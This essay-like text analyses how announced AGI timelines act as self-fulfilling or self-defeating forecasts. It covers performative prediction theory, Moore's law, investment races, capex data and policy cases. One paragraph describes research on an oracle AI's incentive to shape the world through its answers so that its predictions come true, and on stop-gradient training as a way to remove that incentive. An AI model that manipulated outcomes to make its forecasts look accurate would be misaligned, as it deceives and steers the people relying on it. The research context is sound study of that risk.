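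AGI forecasters are far from knowing this curve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field doesn't yet have enough resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its methods are. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment. The answers would show part of how the outcome depends on people's choices, which a forecast of a single date leaves out.

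### Performative stability and performative optimality

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem with algorithms. A bank's model may predict that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. For such cases Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, separated two ways for a prediction to be good:

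- A prediction is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would have fitted better with the outcomes that this one brought about.
- A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each possible prediction is judged against the outcomes that it would itself bring about.

In the invented example, a stable forecast is a fixed point, one that comes true when announced. With the gradual response, 10 years is both stable and optimal. With the funding threshold, 5 and 10 years are both stable, and they are equally optimal because neither has any error. With the alarm threshold, no forecast is stable, but some are better than others. Announcing 6 years leads to a wait of 10 years, an error of 4 years, while announcing 6 years and a day leads to a wait of 5 years, an error of about 1 year.

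The usual remedy when a model stops fitting its data is to retrain it on newer data, which is like working through Morgenstern's regress step by step. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable point if small changes in the model have a small enough effect on outcomes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under the gradual response, repeated corrections settle in this way. With the funding threshold, corrections that start from 2 years settle at 5 and those that start from 8 years settle at 10, so the result depends on the developer's first forecast. But AGI arrives only once, so a developer cannot repeatedly correct its forecast date against results.

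A forecast is stable if it matches the true probability after publication, and optimal if it has the lowest average error. When the outcome is a matter of chance, the stable forecast may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and their formula can also be applied to timelines. Suppose a developer publishes the probability that AGI will arrive within five years, and the true chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published figure exceeds 50%. If the developer publishes 75%, the true chance is 75%, so the forecast is stable. If it publishes 83%, the true chance is only about 77%. Yet the exaggerated forecast has the lower average squared error, at 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the outcome less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds. Rewarding forecasters for low squared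 error can therefore encourage them to exaggerate.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine a related incentive for an "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions but can influence the world through its answers. Such a system has a reason to prefer predictions that make the world easier to predict. Stop-gradients remove that reason by giving the system no credit during training for how its prediction changes the outcome.

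A stable forecast can even be the worst one available. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest error when each model is judged on the outcomes it produces. For a range of effect sizes in that case, retraining reliably leads to this model. They compare stable models to people in an online echo chamber, who hear their opinions confirmed by an audience that those opinions attracted.

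### Forecasts that pass every test but say little

The 1954 papers showed that correct forecasts exist under certain conditions but gave no practical way to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method that works even when reactions change abruptly with the forecast, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range. The forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds, adjusts them as results come in, and then picks one of the prediction rules used in those rounds at random. The final predictions match outcomes on average, and can also do so within many subgroups.

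Choosing the announcement at random gets around the jump. In the alarm threshold example, suppose a developer announces 6 years with a probability of 20%, and six years and a day with a probability of 80%. The first announcement leads to a wait of 10 years and the second to a wait of 5, so the average wait is 6 years, about the same as the average announcement. The developer is right on average but wrong every time, by either four years or about one. Someone who treats the two nearly identical announcements as the same forecast would find that forecast correct on average.

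Perdomo uses a similar construction to show how little such accuracy may be worth. The true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above 50%. A forecaster who sometimes publishes 50% and sometimes a figure very slightly above it can pass, to any precision, every test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. But the event is then as likely to happen as not, and the forecast explains none of the variation in what happens. Publishing 0% or 100% instead would have made the prediction right 99 times in 100, with an average squared error of 0.01 rather than 0.25.

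Perdomo points out that someone looking only at the results could mistake the mixing forecaster for an excellent one with no influence on events. He proposes that forecasters instead steer outcomes deliberately. That makes sense for a hospital, which wants its predictions to lead to fewer deaths. It is less attractive for AGI, because the outcome that is easiest to predict need not be one that anyone wants. The method also needs many rounds of feedback, which a one-off prediction of a date cannot provide.

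### Moore's law

For decades the chip industry organised itself around a forecast. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in the magazine *Electronics* that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for ten years, to about 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. The forecast became known as Moore's law.

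Moore had described a trend, but chipmakers gradually turned it into a schedule. Each new generation of chips needs printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, design software and test equipment from different companies. A supplier that finishes its machine three years before the others are ready has nobody to sell it to. From the early 1990s the American industry published a shared roadmap, and by the end of the decade trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined it. The roadmap listed what each generation would require, up to about fifteen years ahead, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. Researchers could see which problems to work on and when the industry would need the answers.

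In 1996 Gordon Moore said his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to the pace it predicted. In Palacio-Vera's terms, these companies were trackers, though they sometimes moved faster than forecast. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with 0.18-micrometre features for 2001, but manufacturers were selling them in 1999.

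It is hard to estimate how much of the progress came from the shared expectation. The trend had run for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, and smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, so companies had good reason to keep shrinking them anyway. The roadmap probably affected the timing of each generation more than the direction of the technology.

Expecting faster chips could not remove the physical limits on their speed. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept chips from overheating. In the mid-2000s this stopped working well, partly because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 in 2004, and clock speeds levelled off across the industry. Chipmakers kept adding transistors, but used them to put several processors on one chip instead of making a single processor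 much faster.

The economic limits came from the cost of factories, which rose with each generation until few companies could afford to continue. When GlobalFoundries gave up on its 7-nanometre process in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to make the most advanced chips. Intel had admitted in 2015 that the time between its chip generations had grown to about two and a half years. Its next generation, originally due in 2016, reached volume production in 2019. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, although nearly everyone involved would have profited if the old pace had continued.

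AI timelines resemble the chipmakers' roadmap insofar as progress depends on chips, electricity and data centres, which suppliers can schedule together if they all expect the demand. The research is less like chipmaking. Chipmakers were repeatedly improving a technique they understood, and every few years they found out whether they were on schedule. The red entries in their roadmap marked the problems in their way. Nobody has an agreed list of such problems for AGI, so investors who act on a predicted date cannot be sure their money is going towards the obstacle that matters.

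## Effects on competitors' investment

A developer's early date for AGI can give rival companies a reason to spend more, even if they think the date is probably wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is deciding how fast to build data centres. If it builds fast and AGI comes late, it wastes $200 billion on chips that go out of date before anyone needs them. If it builds slowly and AGI comes early, it loses its place in the market. At an estimated 10% chance of early arrival, building fast pays only if that place is worth more than $1.8 trillion. If a rival's announcement raises the company's estimate to 20%, the threshold falls to $800 billion, even though the company still expects the rival to miss its date.

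An announcement can also make reaching AGI first seem more valuable. According to an opinion column in Mint, an AI company raising money benefits if investors believe that whoever reaches AGI first will have something close to a permanent global monopoly. A rival that believes this too has much more to lose by being late, because coming second would be worth very little.

### From a date to a data centre

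Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how hype gives investors the impression that an opportunity is about to close, and how the fear of missing it pushes them to commit money quickly. Venture capital funds are especially susceptible because they back companies that make no profit yet but might grow enormously. The paper analyses what AGI's promoters have said and doesn't measure how much money followed.

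*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a 2026 paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, calls large cloud companies' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) "partly defensive". These companies rent out computing power, and one that doesn't invest may lose its business customers' computing work and its partnerships with AI developers.

Data centres and their power supply take years to build, so developers sign contracts far ahead. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), Bernstein analysts put OpenAI's agreements at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, usually for five to eight years. Anthropic's contracts are harder to leave. The investor newsletter AIStockWire (2026), citing Anthropic's share-offering documents, reports that $441.7 billion of the company's $671.5 billion in computing contracts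 is non-cancelable. Under some of these contracts, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum whether or not it uses the computing power, though it can end them if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

Once a company has signed a contract for computing capacity, it has already committed most of the cost of another large training run, so it has a reason to go ahead even if the forecast behind the contract starts to look doubtful. But the headline totals overstate how firmly some companies are committed. In its estimate, Bernstein assumes that every OpenAI contract runs to plan. OpenAI mostly pays as suppliers deliver capacity, so delays and cancellations would reduce the bill.

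*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 paper, describes an arrangement in which a cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money on that company's computing services. The cloud company earns revenue from the spending and also gains if its stake rises in value. A prediction of rapid progress could lead investors to value the developer more highly, which would let it raise more money and order more computing power.

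Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes the full chain, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, capability may raise productivity, and expectations of productivity then affect the supply of finance. Herrera presents these links as concepts for others to test. The link from infrastructure to capability matters most to whether a predicted date proves right, and it holds only to the extent that a shortage of computing power limits progress.

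### How promises become requirements

In the 1990s, the Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip explained how a promise about a technology can turn into an obligation to build it. Someone promises that a technical option will work and be useful. If funders and other researchers accept the promise, they put it on a shared agenda and then turn it into specifications, budgets and deadlines. After that, anyone in the field who ignores it has to explain why. The people who made the promise get money and time to work on the technology, but they are also expected to deliver results.

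Van Lente and Rip called such a promise a "prospective structure", a story about the future that gives roles to people who haven't yet agreed to them, such as suppliers, customers and competitors. The story becomes real as they take up those roles. One of their cases was membrane technology, which uses thin filters to separate substances. Promises about the field helped bring scattered research together under one name, and funding programmes and research groups then formed around it.

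OpenAI's automated AI researcher could follow the same path. In October 2025 it was a goal with a target date. That goal may lead a data-centre builder to sign a contract for a certain amount of power by a certain month, and a rival laboratory's board to ask its head when the company will have an automated researcher of its own. Neither the builder nor the head of the laboratory needs an opinion about whether OpenAI will succeed, so companies can keep investing in response to the goal after many people have begun to doubt it.

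The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues that claiming AGI is "always on the horizon" keeps money flowing into the computing infrastructure these companies depend on. This differs from van Lente and Rip's account, in which people who make promises eventually have to deliver, because a promise that is always on the horizon has no deadline. The criticism applies better to vague talk of AGI than to OpenAI's March 2028 goal, which the company can visibly miss.

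### Announcements that discourage investment

Companies have long announced products early to hold back competitors. In 1964 IBM announced a computer to compete with Control Data's 6600, then the fastest in the world, but it didn't deliver the first one until 1967. Control Data complained that customers had put off buying the 6600 while they waited for IBM's machine. It sued IBM in 1968, and the companies settled in 1973.

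Economists call announcing a product before its release *preannouncement*. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that it can decide which technology wins when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If enough buyers wait for the announced product, the existing one never gains the users it needs, even if it would have won without the announcement.

A predicted date for AGI could discourage new entrants in a similar way. A start-up that needs five years to build a frontier laboratory may not try if it believes OpenAI will reach AGI in two, and its investors may not pay for the attempt. A laboratory six months behind OpenAI is more likely to speed up. In economic models of patent races from the 1980s, companies that are level with each other spend heavily, and a company that has clearly fallen behind may drop out. The same prediction could therefore raise spending at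 a few leading laboratories and reduce the number of companies that try to join them.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether predictions of rapid progress have deterred a company from investing. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, a 2026 paper, finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply increased their AI-related capital spending from 2023, while Apple made no comparable increase. Apple's managers could hear the same predictions, and may have concluded that it was too late to compete. But they may also have planned to buy AI from other companies, or not believed the predicted dates.

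Listeners may also ignore an announcement if the developer risks nothing by making it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when a false message carries no penalty, it conveys less information the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's. If a developer would benefit from announcing an early date whether or not it was accurate, the announcement gives sceptical investors little reason to change their minds. A date is more credible if missing it would damage the company's reputation, or if the company backs it with money. When OpenAI presented its research goals alongside $1.4 trillion in computing commitments, the commitments were probably more persuasive than the goals.

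### What executives have said

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has most clearly linked spending to the possibility that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive early. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he accepted that Meta might misspend "a couple hundred billion dollars", as Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, but he thought it would be worse to build as if superintelligence were five years away when it was possible in three. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to data centres and other infrastructure in the United States through 2028.

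Zuckerberg's reasoning has the same form as the invented example, and his figure for the waste is similar. But he didn't mention any competitor's announcement, and his timelines of three and five years were hypothetical. He was also defending $600 billion of spending, which gave him a motive to choose the most flattering explanation for it. In the same interview, he said that an AI bubble could well collapse, as earlier booms in railways and internet companies had.

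On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether the industry might have too many data centres by the following year. In his best-known remark on the subject, which has little to do with dates, Pichai replied that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said Google could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business, while failing to be at the front would do it more harm. The analyst also asked whether AI training was about to stop producing gains. Pichai said that other improvements would keep making the models better either way.

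His first reason depends on how long the equipment stays useful. Under the payback test in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, annual revenue from AI has to cover the capital spending divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the cost of the capital. $50 billion of equipment costs $10 billion a year if it lasts five years and $20 billion if it lasts two and a half. AI chips lose much of their value if demand comes late, while buildings and power connections stay useful.

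### Share prices around AI news

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied how share prices moved around 29 releases of frontier models. They ranked companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices moved with the weekly growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. Over the five days around a release, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. After they adjusted for standard influences on share prices, such as company size, the gap shrank to 0.9% and was only marginally significant.

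Investors therefore seem to raise their expectations when a new frontier model comes out. But a release gives customers something to use and test, which a predicted date doesn't. The most exposed shares also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week. The overall gap remained when Borri and colleagues controlled for Google searches for AI, which suggests it reflects more than public excitement.

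The evidence from bond markets is less consistent. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a 2025 paper, finds that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. The combined effect is hard to distinguish from zero, so there is no clear sign that AI releases in general make borrowing for data centres cheaper.

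*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at news about AI agents, including a labour-market report, from January to March 2026. The sharpest price falls came around an event on 24 February, among companies whose revenue the agents threatened most. Trading rose well above normal in service companies (0.73 on a logarithmic scale), but almost as much in the comparison group (0.70). Something other than the news about agents may explain much of the extra trading.

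All three studies measure prices in financial markets. A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, but its board still has to decide to spend it. The largest shock to AI shares in 2025 showed that share prices and spending can diverge widely.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematical and scientific tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek said training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, compared with outside estimates of around $79 million for GPT-4. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures.

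If such a capable model was so cheap to make, AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares closing prices on 24 and 27 January. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17.0%, and an index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1%. The companies buying the chips did much better. Alphabet lost 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, Amazon hardly moved, and Meta gained 1.9%. These are raw price changes from a period when companies were reporting earnings, so Taboga doesn't attribute them to R1 alone.

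The buyers did not cut their budgets. On 4 February Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and it raised that figure twice later in the year. Meta kept to the $60–65 billion that Zuckerberg had announced just before Nvidia's fall, then increased it to $64–72 billion in April. Amazon projected a rise of more than 50% for the year, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

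This counts against the idea that the companies were buying just enough computing power to reach a given capability by a given date, since R1 suggested they would need less. It is consistent with a race, in which a company uses every gain in efficiency to get further ahead, but also with ordinary demand. Taboga notes that cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, with weekly use on OpenRouter growing from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later.

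A second Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, had a different effect on share prices. The model was also close to the frontier but not especially cheap. Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6%, while those of two competing Chinese laboratories, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Falls that large make it harder for a laboratory to raise money by selling shares, so a rival's success can reduce investment as well as encourage it. Other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also affected markets that week.

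### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to figures from the Financial Times that Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The companies raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year, as Fitzgerald (2026) records in *Follow the CAPEX*:

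| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total may mix different periods, because the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports Microsoft's $170 billion as the company's forecast for the financial year ending in June 2027. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

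The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their results for the third quarter of 2026, Finance.ua reports, citing the Financial Times. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in that quarter, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. Some of the fall in market value had causes other than the spending, such as slower growth in Google's search business. The companies kept their plans largely unchanged while their share prices fell, so pressure from shareholders probably did not drive the spending in late 2026.

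OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, and reports of its computing plans differ. Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports that the company gave investors a computing spending target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation. Hess (2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), also in July, gave the new figure as $750 billion by 2030 and said the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge while companies compete for computing power. In November, Bernstein estimated $614 billion by 2030, counting only the contracts OpenAI has disclosed.

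OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher stayed at March 2028 throughout these changes, so the date alone can't explain why the company added at least $150 billion to its plans between February and July. OpenAI may have become more confident of meeting the date, or found that it needed more computing power to serve its customers.

### Separating announcements from real progress

AI also became much more capable over these years, which gave companies a reason to invest regardless of predictions. Rivals who spend more after a bold announcement may be responding to the model that the laboratory releases a few months later. Spending began to rise in 2023, after ChatGPT's success had shown that people wanted the technology and well before OpenAI set its 2028 goal, which fits this explanation.

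Growing revenue is another explanation for the investment. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* says the 2025 investment wave can be seen as a direct response to demand, since by most estimates more than a billion people already used AI services. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and by 39% at Amazon's. Microsoft spent less than it had planned that quarter because some suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

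Demand explains less of OpenAI's spending, because the investors who cover its losses are paying for what they think the company will become. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Sostav (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash over the year and to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

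Part of the demand for cloud companies' services depends on the same expectations. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing power. When either of them pays with money from investors betting on future AI, the cloud company records it as ordinary revenue. A study that treated cloud revenue as a measure of real demand would therefore underestimate the influence of predictions.

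Cheap capital is a weaker explanation for the latest increases. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026 (LaC News24, 2026), so easy access to credit helped. But interest rates were rising by the autumn, and United Daily News reports that investors had begun to worry about smaller cloud companies' borrowing costs. Alphabet nevertheless confirmed that it would spend much more in 2027.

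Companies might also overspend on AI even if they heard no predictions. The 2026 paper *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* models firms whose returns rise exponentially with the quality of their AI. To stay ahead, each firm invests as much as it can afford, and most never earn the money back. They only need to know that the best AI earns far more than the others.

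To isolate the effect of a prediction, a researcher would need cases where a developer published a predicted date without also releasing a model, reporting results or signing a contract. The researcher could then check whether competitors raised their budgets more than they did after releases that came with no prediction. It would help if someone other than the developer had chosen the timing, for example when a newspaper published a leaked internal forecast. None of the three event studies isolates predictions this way. Borri and colleagues' study has the most suitable design, but it would need a list of dated predictions in place of the 29 releases, and data on budgets as well as share prices.

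Few companies can spend on this scale, and they revise their forecasts only about once a quarter, so even a well-designed study of budgets would have little data. Researchers could collect more through an experiment in which they give fund managers the same technical evidence, show a random half of them a developer's predicted date, and ask how much each would invest. That would measure how much the date changes investors' judgement, though they might act differently with real money. Board papers would be more direct evidence. They could show that a board approved a larger sum for a data centre because the proposal cited a rival's predicted date, which would be an effect of the prediction regardless of the state of the technology.

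## Effects on governments

Governments have powers that AI companies can't buy, such as granting permits for power stations, limiting chip exports and exempting companies from regulation. Officials who believe a company's predicted date for advanced AI may use these powers earlier than planned, or use them differently, which could speed up or delay its arrival.

### How a predicted date reaches officials

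AI companies often give their predictions to officials directly. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee and divided the dangers of AI into near-term, medium-term and long-term. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, organises his argument around the same three periods, although he criticises how AI companies talk to governments. In February 2025 the White House science office asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied, Just Security reports. Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to the Associated Press.

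People who move from AI developers to government also bring their expectations with them. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had previously led alignment research at OpenAI, was appointed head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. Other officials learn the predicted dates from newspapers and podcasts.

Private briefings and conversations leave little public record, and even written submissions can be hard to trace. The government asked respondents to state that officials could reuse their submissions "without attribution", and OpenAI (2025) opened its reply to the White House with that statement. Federal policy could therefore repeat a company's wording without naming the source.

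Three questions help to establish whether a prediction influenced a policy:

- Did officials cite the date?
- Did policy change afterwards?
- Would other causes have been too weak to produce the change on their own?

Answering yes to all three questions would be good evidence of influence. A missing citation is only weak evidence against it, since officials may rely on a date without mentioning it. They may also cite a date to justify something they had already decided to do. The question about other causes is usually the hardest to answer, because American officials were worried about Chinese technology long before AI companies began naming dates for AGI.

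### Japan's Fifth Generation project

An older forecast, whose deadline has passed, shows how the test works. In October 1981 Japan's trade and industry ministry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would draw logical inferences from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. A new institute, ICOT, started work in April 1982 on a ten-year schedule. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read book, *The Fifth Generation*, that Japan could take the lead in computing.

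Several governments soon paid for programmes of their own:

| Programme | Start | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | $400 million over ten years |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years, of which £200 million came from the government |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 | $1 billion planned over ten years |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU over five years, half of it public money |

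The influence was clearest in Britain. Its delegation came back from the Tokyo conference alarmed, and ministers set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The committee recommended a national programme. The government had cut back AI research in the 1970s, so it probably wouldn't have spent so much on the field without the news from Japan.

The American case is more doubtful. Managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already wanted a large computing programme for military reasons, and Japan's plans helped them persuade Congress. European officials and electronics companies had begun to discuss joint research before the Tokyo conference, because the companies were losing ground to American and Japanese firms. Japan's announcement may have affected the size and timing of the American and European programmes more than their existence.

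The forecast did not come true. By 1992 ICOT had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up with them, and nobody had a computer that could converse or translate as the ministry had hoped. The Japanese government offered the project's software to the world for free. DARPA had cut much of its own AI work by then. The foreign programmes advanced parallel computing, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, but they couldn't supply the ideas needed to fulfil the forecast.

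The Japanese announcement thus changed other governments' behaviour even though its predictions did not come true. It had an advantage over a company's predicted date because a government had already budgeted for it. But governments provided most of the money in the 1980s, and the programmes shrank when officials lost interest. Private companies now pay for most frontier AI, so they could continue even if governments stopped believing their predicted dates.

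### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme, the first recommendation in the commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), would give the government authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

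The commission gave no date for AGI in this recommendation. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, justified it to Axios (2025) three months later by saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States should get there first. He wanted the government to assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about American complacency than about a shortage of regulation.

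Kuiken's remark suggests that the companies had some influence, since "everyone" was heading for AGI partly because OpenAI and its rivals had said for years that they were trying to build it. But he was responding to their shared goal, and would have had the same reason to act if they had all predicted that AGI would arrive ten years later than they did. The commission exists to study China, and fear of China could explain the proposal almost as well.

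Congress didn't take up the proposal quickly. At the time of the interview, the commissioners were still circulating the report, and members of Congress were busy with the budget. In November 2025 President Trump compared an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but the programme's aim was to use AI and government supercomputers for scientific research. The proposal therefore does badly on the first two questions and is unclear on the third.

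### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a better candidate, because AI companies gave officials predicted dates while the officials were writing it. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027 in its March 2025 submission. The government released the plan on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race", with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

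In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic claimed some credit for the plan, saying that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. It welcomed faster permits for data centres and power, wider use of AI in government, and stronger safety testing. However, other companies also wanted easier permits, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill has reason to stress how much it agrees with them.

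Officials also gave different reasons from Anthropic's. In the plan's introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with expert comments, they argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily. That argument does not depend on how soon AGI arrives. Trump had already made AI dominance federal policy before the companies wrote their submissions, in the executive order of 23 January 2025 that commissioned the plan. OpenAI quoted the order at the top of its submission.

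Developers' influence is more likely to be visible in details that a government pursuing dominance wouldn't obviously have wanted. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (research into how AI models work internally) among the plan's priorities. Amodei had argued in an April 2025 essay that interpretability had to mature before AI became extremely powerful, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. The plan's support for this research fits his argument well, but academics and safety groups had asked for similar funding for years, so the plan could have included it without his influence.

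### Export controls

American limits on chip sales to China are more useful if AGI is close. In a hypothetical case, the controls keep China short of advanced chips until 2032, when its own factories catch up. If AGI arrives in 2028, China will lack the chips to build it at the same time. If it arrives in 2040, the controls will have stopped holding China back eight years earlier, and they may have led China to build those factories faster.

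Amodei's argument for strict export controls on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, relied on his prediction that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips, so if China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems.

The Biden administration imposed the first broad chip export controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have been a response to that kind of argument. Its last major rule, in January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most countries and is a stronger candidate. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's AI adviser, told the *New York Times* two months later that he thought AGI was likely to arrive during Trump's term. So at least one senior official shared the companies' expectations, although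 the interview doesn't establish where he got them or how much they affected the rule.

Policy then moved away from what Amodei wanted. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and an official could prefer that strategy even while accepting Amodei's predicted date.

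### The race argument against regulation

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up AI safety rules to beat its rivals, which he finds among both politicians and companies. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The Chinese government had set 2030 as its deadline for leading the world in AI back in 2017, so OpenAI was using a rival's goal rather than its own forecast to create urgency.

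In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

Abiri thinks the argument needs three assumptions, and he rejects all of them. The first is that a lead lasts. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might give up its safeguards for an advantage that disappears within a year. The second is that rules slow companies down. He argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. The third is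 that moving faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects faster development to spread the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually to produce AGI that nobody can control.

Someone who expects AGI soon can answer Abiri's point about short-lived leads. A six-month lead is worth little if the technology keeps improving for 20 years, but it might be decisive if AGI is five months away and the first country to have it can hold the others back. A company's prediction could have its greatest effect on policy here, because the value of a lead depends on when AGI arrives. But a near date also makes Abiri's last objection more serious, because there would be only five months to find out whether the system was safe.

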